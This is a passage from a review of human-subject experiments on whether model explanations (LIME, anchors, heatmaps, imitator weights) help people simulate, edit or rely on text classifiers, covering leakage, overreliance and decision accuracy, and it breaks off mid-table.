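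Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of the image affected the model's answer, but not which features of those parts mattered. Knowing that the ears mattered doesn't help much if both species' ears look alike. This is less of a problem with highlighted text, because the reader can see which word mattered. But the reader may still not know what the model associates with that word, as the "quentin" example shows.

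### Results from older models

All the text experiments above used models that are now old. Nguyen's network was tiny even by 2017 standards, and BERT dates from 2018. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Nguyen's experiment with human participants and a current language model. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had people guess a model's answers on beer reviews and news items, but explained those answers with broader concepts instead of highlighted words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that sentences were more helpful than single words for predicting newer models' answers, but a language model made the predictions.

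*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that human studies are hard to scale and recent work uses language models instead of people. The older percentages are therefore best read as evidence about the test itself, such as how sensitive it is to random words, not as estimates of how well highlights would explain a current system.

### When the highlights give the answer away

A more basic flaw would remain even with a new model. The explanation method has access to the model's answer when it selects the words, so the highlights can leak that answer to someone who has learned nothing about how the model works. For example, a program could look up the answer and highlight any words in the review that agree with it, such as "brilliant" for a positive answer and "dull" for a negative one. Most film reviews contain both kinds of words, so people would guess the answer nearly every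 time, even though the program used no information about how the model reached it.

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained one program to pick words from a text and another to guess a classifier's answer from those words alone. This setup could produce an extreme form of leakage, in which the two programs end up with a code, such as "the" for every positive text and "a" for every negative one. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins banned very common words and, by the end of training, hid the classifier's answer from the word-picking program 80% of the time. These rules block the crudest codes, but a program that is given the answer can still pick emotive words that match it.

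Nguyen's highlights gave away the network's answer to a lesser extent, because they marked only words that supported it. A worker who saw only praise highlighted in a mixed review could infer that the network had called it positive. The highlighted words may well have been the ones the network used, but a correct guess doesn't show that the worker could predict the network's answer to another review. In practice, people usually see the model's answer next to the explanation, so guessing it has little value in itself. Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the explanations before the test, so that participants could rely only on what they had learned about the model.

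## Do explanations teach people how a model treats new and edited texts?

Someone who has learned from explanations how a model works should be able to predict its answer to a text shown without an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

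Each participant worked with one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five words with their weights. Anchors named one or a few words whose presence was enough to determine the model's answer. Decision-boundary explanations changed the text one word at a time until the model's answer flipped. Prototype explanations came from a separate network that classifies a text by finding the most similar stored example, and they showed that example and up to six important words. The composite explanations combined all four.

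### Predicting answers to new texts

In the forward simulation test, participants first studied 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's answer but no explanation. They then predicted the model's answers for 16 or 32 new examples, without looking back at the old ones. Next they studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new examples. The gain from an explanation method is the second prediction score minus the first.

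Testing people on different texts from the ones they saw explained prevents the explanations from giving away the model's answers. LIME's display included an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who saw it during the test could have read off the answer. Nguyen's workers saw highlights on the same texts they were guessing about. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that highlights could encode the answer by marking the first word for one answer and the second word for the other.

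The first round of predictions provides a baseline. Participants averaged 69.7% on the forward test before they saw any explanation, so the final score alone would have overstated how much the explanations taught them. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but by then participants had also studied the examples twice and answered the same questions once. A control group that completed both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice helped.

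Hase and Bansal also chose the test examples so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. The text classifier was right about 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample a participant could have scored about 81% by labelling each review correctly and ignoring the model. On the balanced sample, that strategy scores 50%. Participants who ignore the model can still score above 50%, though, if they make some of the same mistakes as the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models acting as simulated participants did make some of the same mistakes, scoring above 70% on several balanced collections when they knew only the task and the names of the classes.

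Finally, participants had to answer every question. Suppose an explanation teaches people that the model classifies any review containing "masterpiece" as positive. If they could skip the other reviews, they might score 100% with a rule that covers one review in a hundred.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has since applied a similar before-and-after design to language models' explanations of their own answers.

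### Predicting answers to edited texts

The counterfactual simulation test had two rounds. In the first, participants saw a text, its correct label, the model's answer and an edited version of the text, and predicted the model's answer to the edited version. In the second, they repeated the task on the same texts, this time with an explanation of the original answer. Leakage is less of a danger here because participants already know the answer being explained. The edit changed the model's answer in half of the cases, so always repeating the original answer would score 50%.

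A program produced 10,000 variants of each text by swapping words for related ones, then picked one at random from those for which the model gave the answer the researchers needed. Hase and Bansal admit that no reviewer would write some of the resulting sentences. They kept them because they wanted to cover all of the model's behaviour, including its answers to unnatural sentences.

This test was harder for participants, who averaged 63.1% before seeing explanations, compared with 69.7% in the forward test. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of software that recommends things to groups, also found that people did worse on counterfactual questions than on predicting the system's output. They took about twice as long on the counterfactual questions, probably because each one required them to work through the system's behaviour several times.

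### When the explanation stays on the screen

Researchers cannot always withhold explanations during the test, because some kinds, such as explanations written in sentences, often make sense only next to the text they explain. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, people predicted 81% of a model's answers on beer reviews and 71% on news items without explanations, and did better with them. But they could see the explanations while they guessed, so some of the improvement may have come from leakage.

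Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this statistically. They had an observer predict a model's answer three times: from the text alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, it counts as leaking. The gain for one text is 1 if adding the explanation to the text turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Then:

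adjusted score = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 25 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5 points. The plain average gain is 19 points, but the adjusted score is 10.

The correction can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, the observer correctly predicted 92.3% of the answers when given explanations from a model that wrote each explanation to fit its answer, and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. After the correction, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones scored 14.7. The observer was a language model. Hase and colleagues checked it by making 600 sets of predictions themselves, and these moderately matched the observer's.

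An explanation can leak the answer and still be good, because it's hard to give a good reason for an answer without revealing it. By the observer's estimate, human explanations leaked 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on pairs of sentences. The correction is also incomplete, because gains from leaking explanations still make up half of the score, whatever caused them. Removing the explanations is therefore a cleaner solution where the task allows it.

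Another option is to design explanations that can't leak the class. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people jagged curves and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. The class depended on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, but the stretch's position had nothing to do with the class, so participants had to look at the curve underneath to work out the rule.

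Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, people predicted only 69% of the classifications on average, against 50% for guessing. Scores fell into two clusters, with 23 of the 51 participants getting at least 80% right and many of the others close to guessing. When the heatmap overlapped the right stretch of the curve by only 70%, the average fell to 54%. The experiment used curves rather than texts and had no group without a heatmap, but it shows that a faithful explanation can fail to teach many people even a simple rule.

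### Small gains and wide margins

Hase and Bansal's participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different explanation method and a different kind of data, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of its 95% confidence interval. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine text and tabular data, so the same answers appear in both pairs of columns.

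| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

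Only two of the twenty results are statistically significant: those for LIME on tables and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. If no explanation had any effect, chance would produce about one significant result in twenty, so neither is very secure. No method clearly helped on text, but LIME's interval for text runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so it could still be quite useful there.

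LIME may have done better on tables because every row has the same columns. A participant who learns how the model treats age can use that on the next row, but a word that LIME marks in one review may never appear again. With only 16 explained reviews, a participant is unlikely to see many of the words that matter in the test.

Some participants in the forward test also reported trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples when they had to make predictions. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stayed next to the text, and Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when shown this way. The prototype result also applies more narrowly than the others, because prototype explanations come with their own network and so can't explain an existing classifier.

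Single words also helped little in the more recent test by Hong and Roth, in which a language model made the predictions. Naming the most important word changed the share of exactly correct predictions by between −1.1 and +0.6 points.

### Why "a bittersweet film" defeated every method

The model classified the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations of the first classification, participants predicted the second correctly in only 7 of 13 responses, and no explanation method improved predictions over the first round.

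The anchor for this review was the word "bittersweet", meaning that the model would very probably answer "positive" as long as that word was present. The edit removed the word, so the rule no longer applied, and the anchor gave the participant no information about how the model would answer without it.

LIME's display was misleading. It showed a baseline of 0.91 in favour of "positive" and five words with weights below 0.04 in magnitude. Three of those words changed in the edited version. Even in the worst case, removing them would leave a total above 0.83, so a participant who followed the numbers would have expected the answer to stay positive. LIME's weights estimate only the effect of removing a word, so they gave no information about the effect of replacing one with "devoid".

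The decision-boundary explanation did show a version that the model classified as negative: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". To use it, a participant had to decide whether "teary" and "devoid" would affect the model the way "sappy" and "link" had, and nothing in the explanation helped with that. The prototype was a review that praised another film's director for handling a sappy screenplay, and it had no important words marked.

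The explanations did better on an easier case. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the funny moment. LIME's positive weight was mostly on "funny" and "moment", which suggested the answer would stay the same, and it did. With LIME or prototypes, 5 of 6 responses were right, up from 3 of 6.

In both cases, participants had to generalize from words the model had been given to words it hadn't. They could do so when the edit kept the important words. When the edit replaced them, participants needed to know how the model treats a group of similar words, which a list of scores for one sentence does not show.

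### People's ratings are a poor guide

Hase and Bansal also had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system had reached its answer. On tables, the composite explanations got the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The researchers compared each rating in the counterfactual test with whether the same person's prediction was right, to see whether ratings picked out the individual explanations that helped. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On tables, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Ratings therefore did not predict who would answer correctly. The intervals are wide enough to allow a real link, since 5 points per step would add up to a large difference over a seven-point scale, but a researcher with only the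 ratings could not have told which explanations worked.

Ratings may partly measure whether an explanation gives away the answer. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of written explanations from online workers, and this leakage predicted the ratings better than anything else they measured. On pairs of sentences, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 out of 5 and the others averaged 3.02. The difference is small, but the ratings showed no clear relationship with how much an explanation improved predictions.

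In the experiment with curves, people who had learned almost nothing often thought they understood. Of the participants whose heatmaps were only 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps, although the 55% group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Across all groups, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was at most 0.24. Baer and colleagues found a somewhat closer link among people with perfect heatmaps, up to 0.43, so ratings seem to be least informative when the explanations are bad. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports a similar result for software that explained how to make the most of Social Security. Users were satisfied even with explanations that had no real content, and only a performance test identified the useful ones.

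### Editing a text to change the model's mind

A person can learn something true about a model and still be unable to guess its answers. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, therefore asked 173 online workers to guess a model's answers and also to edit texts to make the model less confident in its answers.

The texts were hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fake. People can tell the two apart only about 60% of the time, while the models in the experiment were right 88% to 90% of the time. This task partly achieves what balancing right and wrong answers would, because participants can't get a good score by relying on their own judgement of the review.

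For each review, participants guessed whether the model had called it genuine or fake. They then saw the model's answer and its confidence (the probability it gave that answer), and had up to three minutes to lower the confidence by rewriting the review. The screen updated the confidence as they typed. It also highlighted words according to their scores during training, but not during the test. One test review followed every two training reviews, to make remembering easier than it had been for Hase and Bansal's students. Each participant completed 20 training and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes.

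Participants' edits had to preserve what the review said about the stay. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not invent an unfriendly receptionist. Without this rule, they could have replaced the review with a different one.

Some participants worked with logistic regression and the rest with BERT. For BERT, the researchers tried LIME, Integrated Gradients, and highlights based on the weights of a logistic regression trained to imitate BERT's answers on about 13,700 additional reviews. It matched BERT's answers 88% of the time. During their training, one group of participants also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for "genuine" and the 20 for "fake".

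| Model | Explanation in training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test | Answers changed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 8.0 points | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
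| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Imitator's word weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | Imitator's weights and cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved participants' guesses of the model's output, and accuracy stayed between 53% and 61% in every group. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, because participants could edit the texts themselves and see how the model's output changed. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

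The methods did differ on the editing task. In the test, participants who had trained with the imitator's weights and cue words lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the no-explanation control, and changed its answer on almost a third of the reviews. After adjusting for which reviews people had edited, Arora and colleagues estimate that this group lowered confidence by 14.3 points more than the control, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9. The estimated advantage for the imitator's weights without the cue words was 5.0 points, and the interval just included zero. LIME's group did slightly worse than the control, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

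The result for logistic regression is less certain than Arora and colleagues' discussion suggests. They describe the 3-point advantage at test as significant at the 5% level, but their table gives 2.9 points with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 and marks it as significant only at the 10% level. The weaker description is safer because the interval includes zero.

With Integrated Gradients, participants did much better than the control while they could see the highlights (the training column), and about the same once they couldn't (the test column). The highlights helped them choose which words to change in the review in front of them, but they learned little they could use on the next one. Taking the explanations away matters because researchers who kept the highlights on screen would have concluded that the method worked.

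LIME did poorly even though people used its scores. In the LIME group, 67% of the first substitutions were on the fifth of words with the highest scores, a larger share than for any other explanation. But those edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits guided by Integrated Gradients or by the imitator.

A simple imitation of BERT taught people more about BERT than methods that examine BERT itself. One likely reason is that the imitator gives a word the same weight in every review, so a participant can learn it once, while a word's score from LIME or Integrated Gradients can differ from review to review. The list of cue words can also suggest words to add as well as words to remove. Participants did remember it, since 18% of their insertions in the test contained a cue word even though the list was no longer visible. But no group saw a similar list drawn from LIME or Integrated Gradients,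 so part of the advantage may come from having a list at all rather than from the imitator.

### What editing measures that guessing misses

A person has to combine the effects of all the words in a text to guess a model's answer, but can lower the model's confidence by knowing just one word that matters and which way it shifts the prediction.

Suppose a participant has learned that "family" counts towards "fake" in a logistic regression, with a weight of 0.8 in log-odds. The other hundred words in the review might add up to anything from −3 to +3, and the participant doesn't know the total, so seeing "family" hardly helps them guess the model's answer. But once they know that the answer is "fake", they can be certain that deleting "family" will make the model less confident, whatever the other words add up to and even if they don't know the size of the weight.

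This fits other tasks, where people are much better at judging a word's direction and relative strength than at putting a number on it. It would also explain why the group with cue words was the best at changing BERT's answers but no better than the control group at predicting them. They would have learned some of the words that matter and the direction of each word's effect, but not how to combine those effects.

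The same edit also lowers the probability more when the model's original prediction is uncertain than when it is nearly certain. To account for this, Arora and colleagues divided participants into five sets, gave everyone in a set the same test reviews, and adjusted for differences between the sets in their analysis. Otherwise, a group that happened to get reviews with uncertain predictions would have looked more skilful.

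Some of the fall in confidence comes from trial and error, because participants could watch the confidence figure change as they typed. The BERT control group lowered it by 9.2 points without any explanation, which shows roughly how much trial and error contributes. Only the difference from that control can be attributed to what the explanations taught.

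## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

People use models to help them decide things such as whether a hotel review is fake or what a contract allows. A decision study is an experiment that measures whether people make better decisions when they see an explanation with the model's answer than when they see the answer alone.

### What counts as an improvement

A full decision study measures the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone, the person who sees the model's answer, and the person who sees the answer with an explanation. Suppose the results are 60%, 80%, 75% and 77%. Seeing the answer raised the person's accuracy by 15 points, and adding the explanation raised it by only 2 more. The model alone was more accurate than the person who had both the answer and the explanation.

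Overall accuracy can also hide a harmful effect. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right, and people accept or reject each answer. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Without explanations, people accept 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% and 70%. They end up with 82 correct decisions in both cases, but explanations lead them to accept 14 wrong answers instead of 10.

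| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers rejected (out of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 14 |

Accuracy stays at 82%, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the explanations had no effect. But the explanations increase overreliance (accepting the model's answer when it is wrong) from 10 cases to 14. People therefore catch fewer of the model's mistakes, even though they may have been included to catch them.

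Write m for the share of the model's answers that are right, a for the share of right answers that people accept, and b for the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − b)

With m = 0.8, one extra point in a makes up for four extra points in b. If the model were right only half the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy from 70% to 62.5%.

Explanations can also seem to help when they only make people accept more of the model's answers. If acceptance rises from 80% to 90% for right answers and from 60% to 70% for wrong ones, accuracy with the original model rises from 72% to 78%. But the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so people have not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

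A person who agrees with a model's wrong answer may have made the same mistake independently, as Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*. Some researchers therefore have people answer before they see the model's answer, then measure how often they keep a correct answer when the model's is wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also describe the model's answer with its confidence as a stronger baseline than the answer alone. Confidence is easy to display, so an explanation should have to improve on it.

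### Choosing and repairing a model

Some decisions are about the model itself, such as which of two classifiers to use. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with their classifier of messages about Christianity and atheism, which had learned to rely on irrelevant words such as "Posting". They trained a second version after removing many such words from the data. The original was right on 94.0% of held-out newsgroup messages and the cleaned version on 88.6%, so anyone choosing by the usual test accuracy would have picked the original. But on web pages about the same subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%.

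Online workers chose which of two classifiers they expected to do better in the real world. They saw up to six messages and, for each message, up to six words that were important to each classifier. A group of 100 workers tested each combination of explanation method and way of selecting messages. Workers were good at picking the better classifier in every combination. They did best with LIME, and they did better when a program selected messages that together covered many important words than when messages were selected at random. But no group saw the messages without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations helped.

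Workers could also repair the bad classifier. Ten people each looked at ten messages, each with ten marked words, and chose words to delete from the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier for each person, gave each new version to five more people, and repeated this once more, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages and knew nothing about machine learning. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average.

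Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of huskies and wolves. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, including a husky in snow that it labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it labeled a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture had affected the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

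This study had no control group either, and some students might have thought of snow on a second look at the same ten pictures, even without the explanations. The increase from 12 to 25 out of 27 is still large, but the fault was very obvious once the explanation highlighted the background.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used less obvious faults. They compared pairs of neural networks that classified product reviews as positive or negative, or abstracts of scientific papers by subject. For the reviews, they stopped training the worse network early. For the abstracts, they trained it on only one narrow topic within each subject. The better networks had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94, and the worse ones 0.81 and 0.85. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

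Participants did one of three tasks:

- They saw a text with each network's top words or phrases highlighted and chose the more reasonable network.
- They saw only three words or phrases that supported a confident answer and guessed the text's class.
- For answers the network was unsure of, they saw its probabilities and the words or phrases for and against its answer, but not the text, and chose the correct class.

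In all, 367 online workers judged the reviews and 121 people with university training judged the abstracts. A right choice earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong choice lost the same amount. "No preference", where allowed, scored 0. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average score for reviews, then for abstracts.

| Explanation | Choosing the better network | Guessing the class | Deciding uncertain cases |
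|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Decision trees that imitate the network | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

LIME was clearly best at showing people which class the network had chosen. But it hardly helped them choose between networks, and it was no better than random words when the network was uncertain. For reviews the network was uncertain about, LIME scored 0.50 when the network's answer was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, compared with 0.53 and −0.43 for random words. People presumably followed the network's probabilities whichever words they saw.

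Workers probably succeeded with Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers because the explanations for the worse one highlighted plainly irrelevant words. An undertrained network's explanations can highlight sensible words even when the network weighs them badly. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found that people preferred explanations with more highlighted pieces of text and rated oddly cut phrases lower, but neither preference helps people identify the better network.

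*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* adds a placebo, an explanation with random importance scores. In its experiment, 796 online workers each made ten choices between two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made it less accurate in New York. Workers chose correctly 61.6% of the time when they saw Shapley values, 54.8% when they saw the placebo, and 50.9% when they saw the weights of a ridge regression, a simple linear model.

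The placebo did better than random guessing because of one version of the task, which included extra features such as listing categories. In that version, accuracy was 60.2% with the placebo, 69.5% with Shapley values and 46.7% with ridge regression. Workers also saw each model's error, and always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in six of the ten comparisons. Shapley values therefore had an advantage of about 9 points over the placebo, rather than the 20 suggested by a comparison with guessing.

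### Fake reviews and random highlights

When people make decisions about individual cases, an explanation may work mainly by persuading them to agree with the model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model, a simple linear classifier, was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct decision.

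| What workers saw with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap improved accuracy by 10.6 points over the answer alone, a large effect. But workers with the heatmap also agreed with the model 78.7% of the time, and someone who accepted the same share of its answers at random would have been right 71.2% of the time. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that workers accepted about 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. Most of their success therefore came from following a model that was much better than they were, and they had little ability to pick out its mistakes.

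Lai and Tan also showed some workers the model's answer with random words shaded. These workers agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only its answer. This is a placebo effect, because the shading contained no information. The real heatmap raised agreement by about 5 more points, which suggests the choice of words also had some influence.

Almost any extra detail seemed to encourage agreement with the model. Workers followed its predictions more often when told it was about 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than guessing. The effect disappeared when the message added that the model was right 5 times out of 10.

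Heatmaps shown without the model's answer improved decisions slightly. One worker's comment suggests why. The worker saw "my" highlighted repeatedly in a fake review among the training examples and looked for the same pattern in other reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that the heatmaps might not have helped at all without those examples.

If the model is much better at the task than the person, it is good for the person to agree with it more often. But letting the model decide alone would be better still, so this kind of experiment can't show whether explanations help people contribute something of their own.

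### When people and models are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) also found that in each of eight earlier experiments where explanations had improved people's performance, the model alone did better than the person and the model together. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for instance, the average error was about $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

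Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to classify beer or book reviews, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each condition, and workers earned extra for high scores. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

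On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either people or the model alone. When they also saw LIME highlights, they reached 88%. On book reviews and LSAT questions too, people improved with the model's help, but explanations made no significant difference beyond confidence, even when a person wrote or selected them.

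Although the totals were similar, explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to trust it less.

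They also tried to reduce overreliance by explaining the two most likely answers whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt the model's answer still have to find the right one, which is especially hard on an LSAT question because three other options remain.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested a more realistic task with people who worked in legal roles. Participants had seven minutes to decide whether a confidentiality agreement supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They could choose to see the model's answer and confidence first. In some conditions they then saw an explanation and could revise their decision. Each condition had 35 to 40 participants, and each participant judged up to six claims.

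| Condition | F1 points below the model alone | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| Also a fictional job role and a "don't know" option | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Also feedback after each decision | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Also highlighted words | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Influential training examples instead of highlighted words | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

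Feedback accounts for most of the improvement. Adding highlights to the feedback brought people only 1.1 points closer to the model. People were right more often when the model was right and less often when it was wrong, as in the invented example with 100 questions. The last column is unstable, though, because the model made few mistakes, and its figure varies between 14.3% and 28.1% even without explanations.

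Some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct answers. In a follow-up, participants judged only claims that the model had supposedly got wrong, and they often disagreed with the official answers. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of the examples and changed the official answer in 11, which raised the participants' F1 score on those 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. Cases that a model appears to get wrong are more likely than others to have a wrong label, which makes overreliance harder to measure.

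*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on tasks that don't involve text. Its model lists the features it has detected before giving an answer. Twelve dermatology clinicians used the model to diagnose skin conditions, and 104 other people used a version that advised them on blackjack. Here too, people agreed with the model more when they saw explanations, but their accuracy did not increase significantly.

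The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to fall short of the AI when the AI was better alone, and to improve on the person when the person was better alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. The experiments covered many kinds of tasks and systems, so explanations could still help in particular cases.

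### More confidence without more accuracy

Showing people a model's answer first and an explanation afterwards separates the effects of the two within the same person. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven master's students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise their choice and rating after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few sentences from a language model.

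| | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. Asking people only how confident they felt would therefore have suggested that the explanation helped, when the improvement came from the answer. The experiment had 27 participants, so it could have missed a small effect of the explanations on accuracy, but a second experiment with 100 students also found no significant benefit. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with the model's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether or not they also saw a heatmap, written explanation or probabilities.

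People can like an explanation without it changing their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found that healthcare staff generally viewed explanations of suggested shift plan changes positively, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often staff accepted the advice or how confident they were. Staff also often misunderstood how the system displayed uncertainty, so showing uncertainty isn't always an easy alternative to explanations.

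*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Forty-eight people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Decisions made with the display showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than decisions made alone, but only marginally less than decisions made with recommendations only.

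Only the comparison with unexplained recommendations measures the display's effect. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so they did not describe any real model. If the display helped, it probably did so by reminding people to think about bias.

### When an explanation makes an answer easier to check

Explanations have helped people more when they gave them something to check the answer against. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that answers factual questions from Wikipedia. In each condition, 75 online workers read or heard 40 of the system's answers, half of them wrong, and accepted or rejected each one. They gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

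| What came with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
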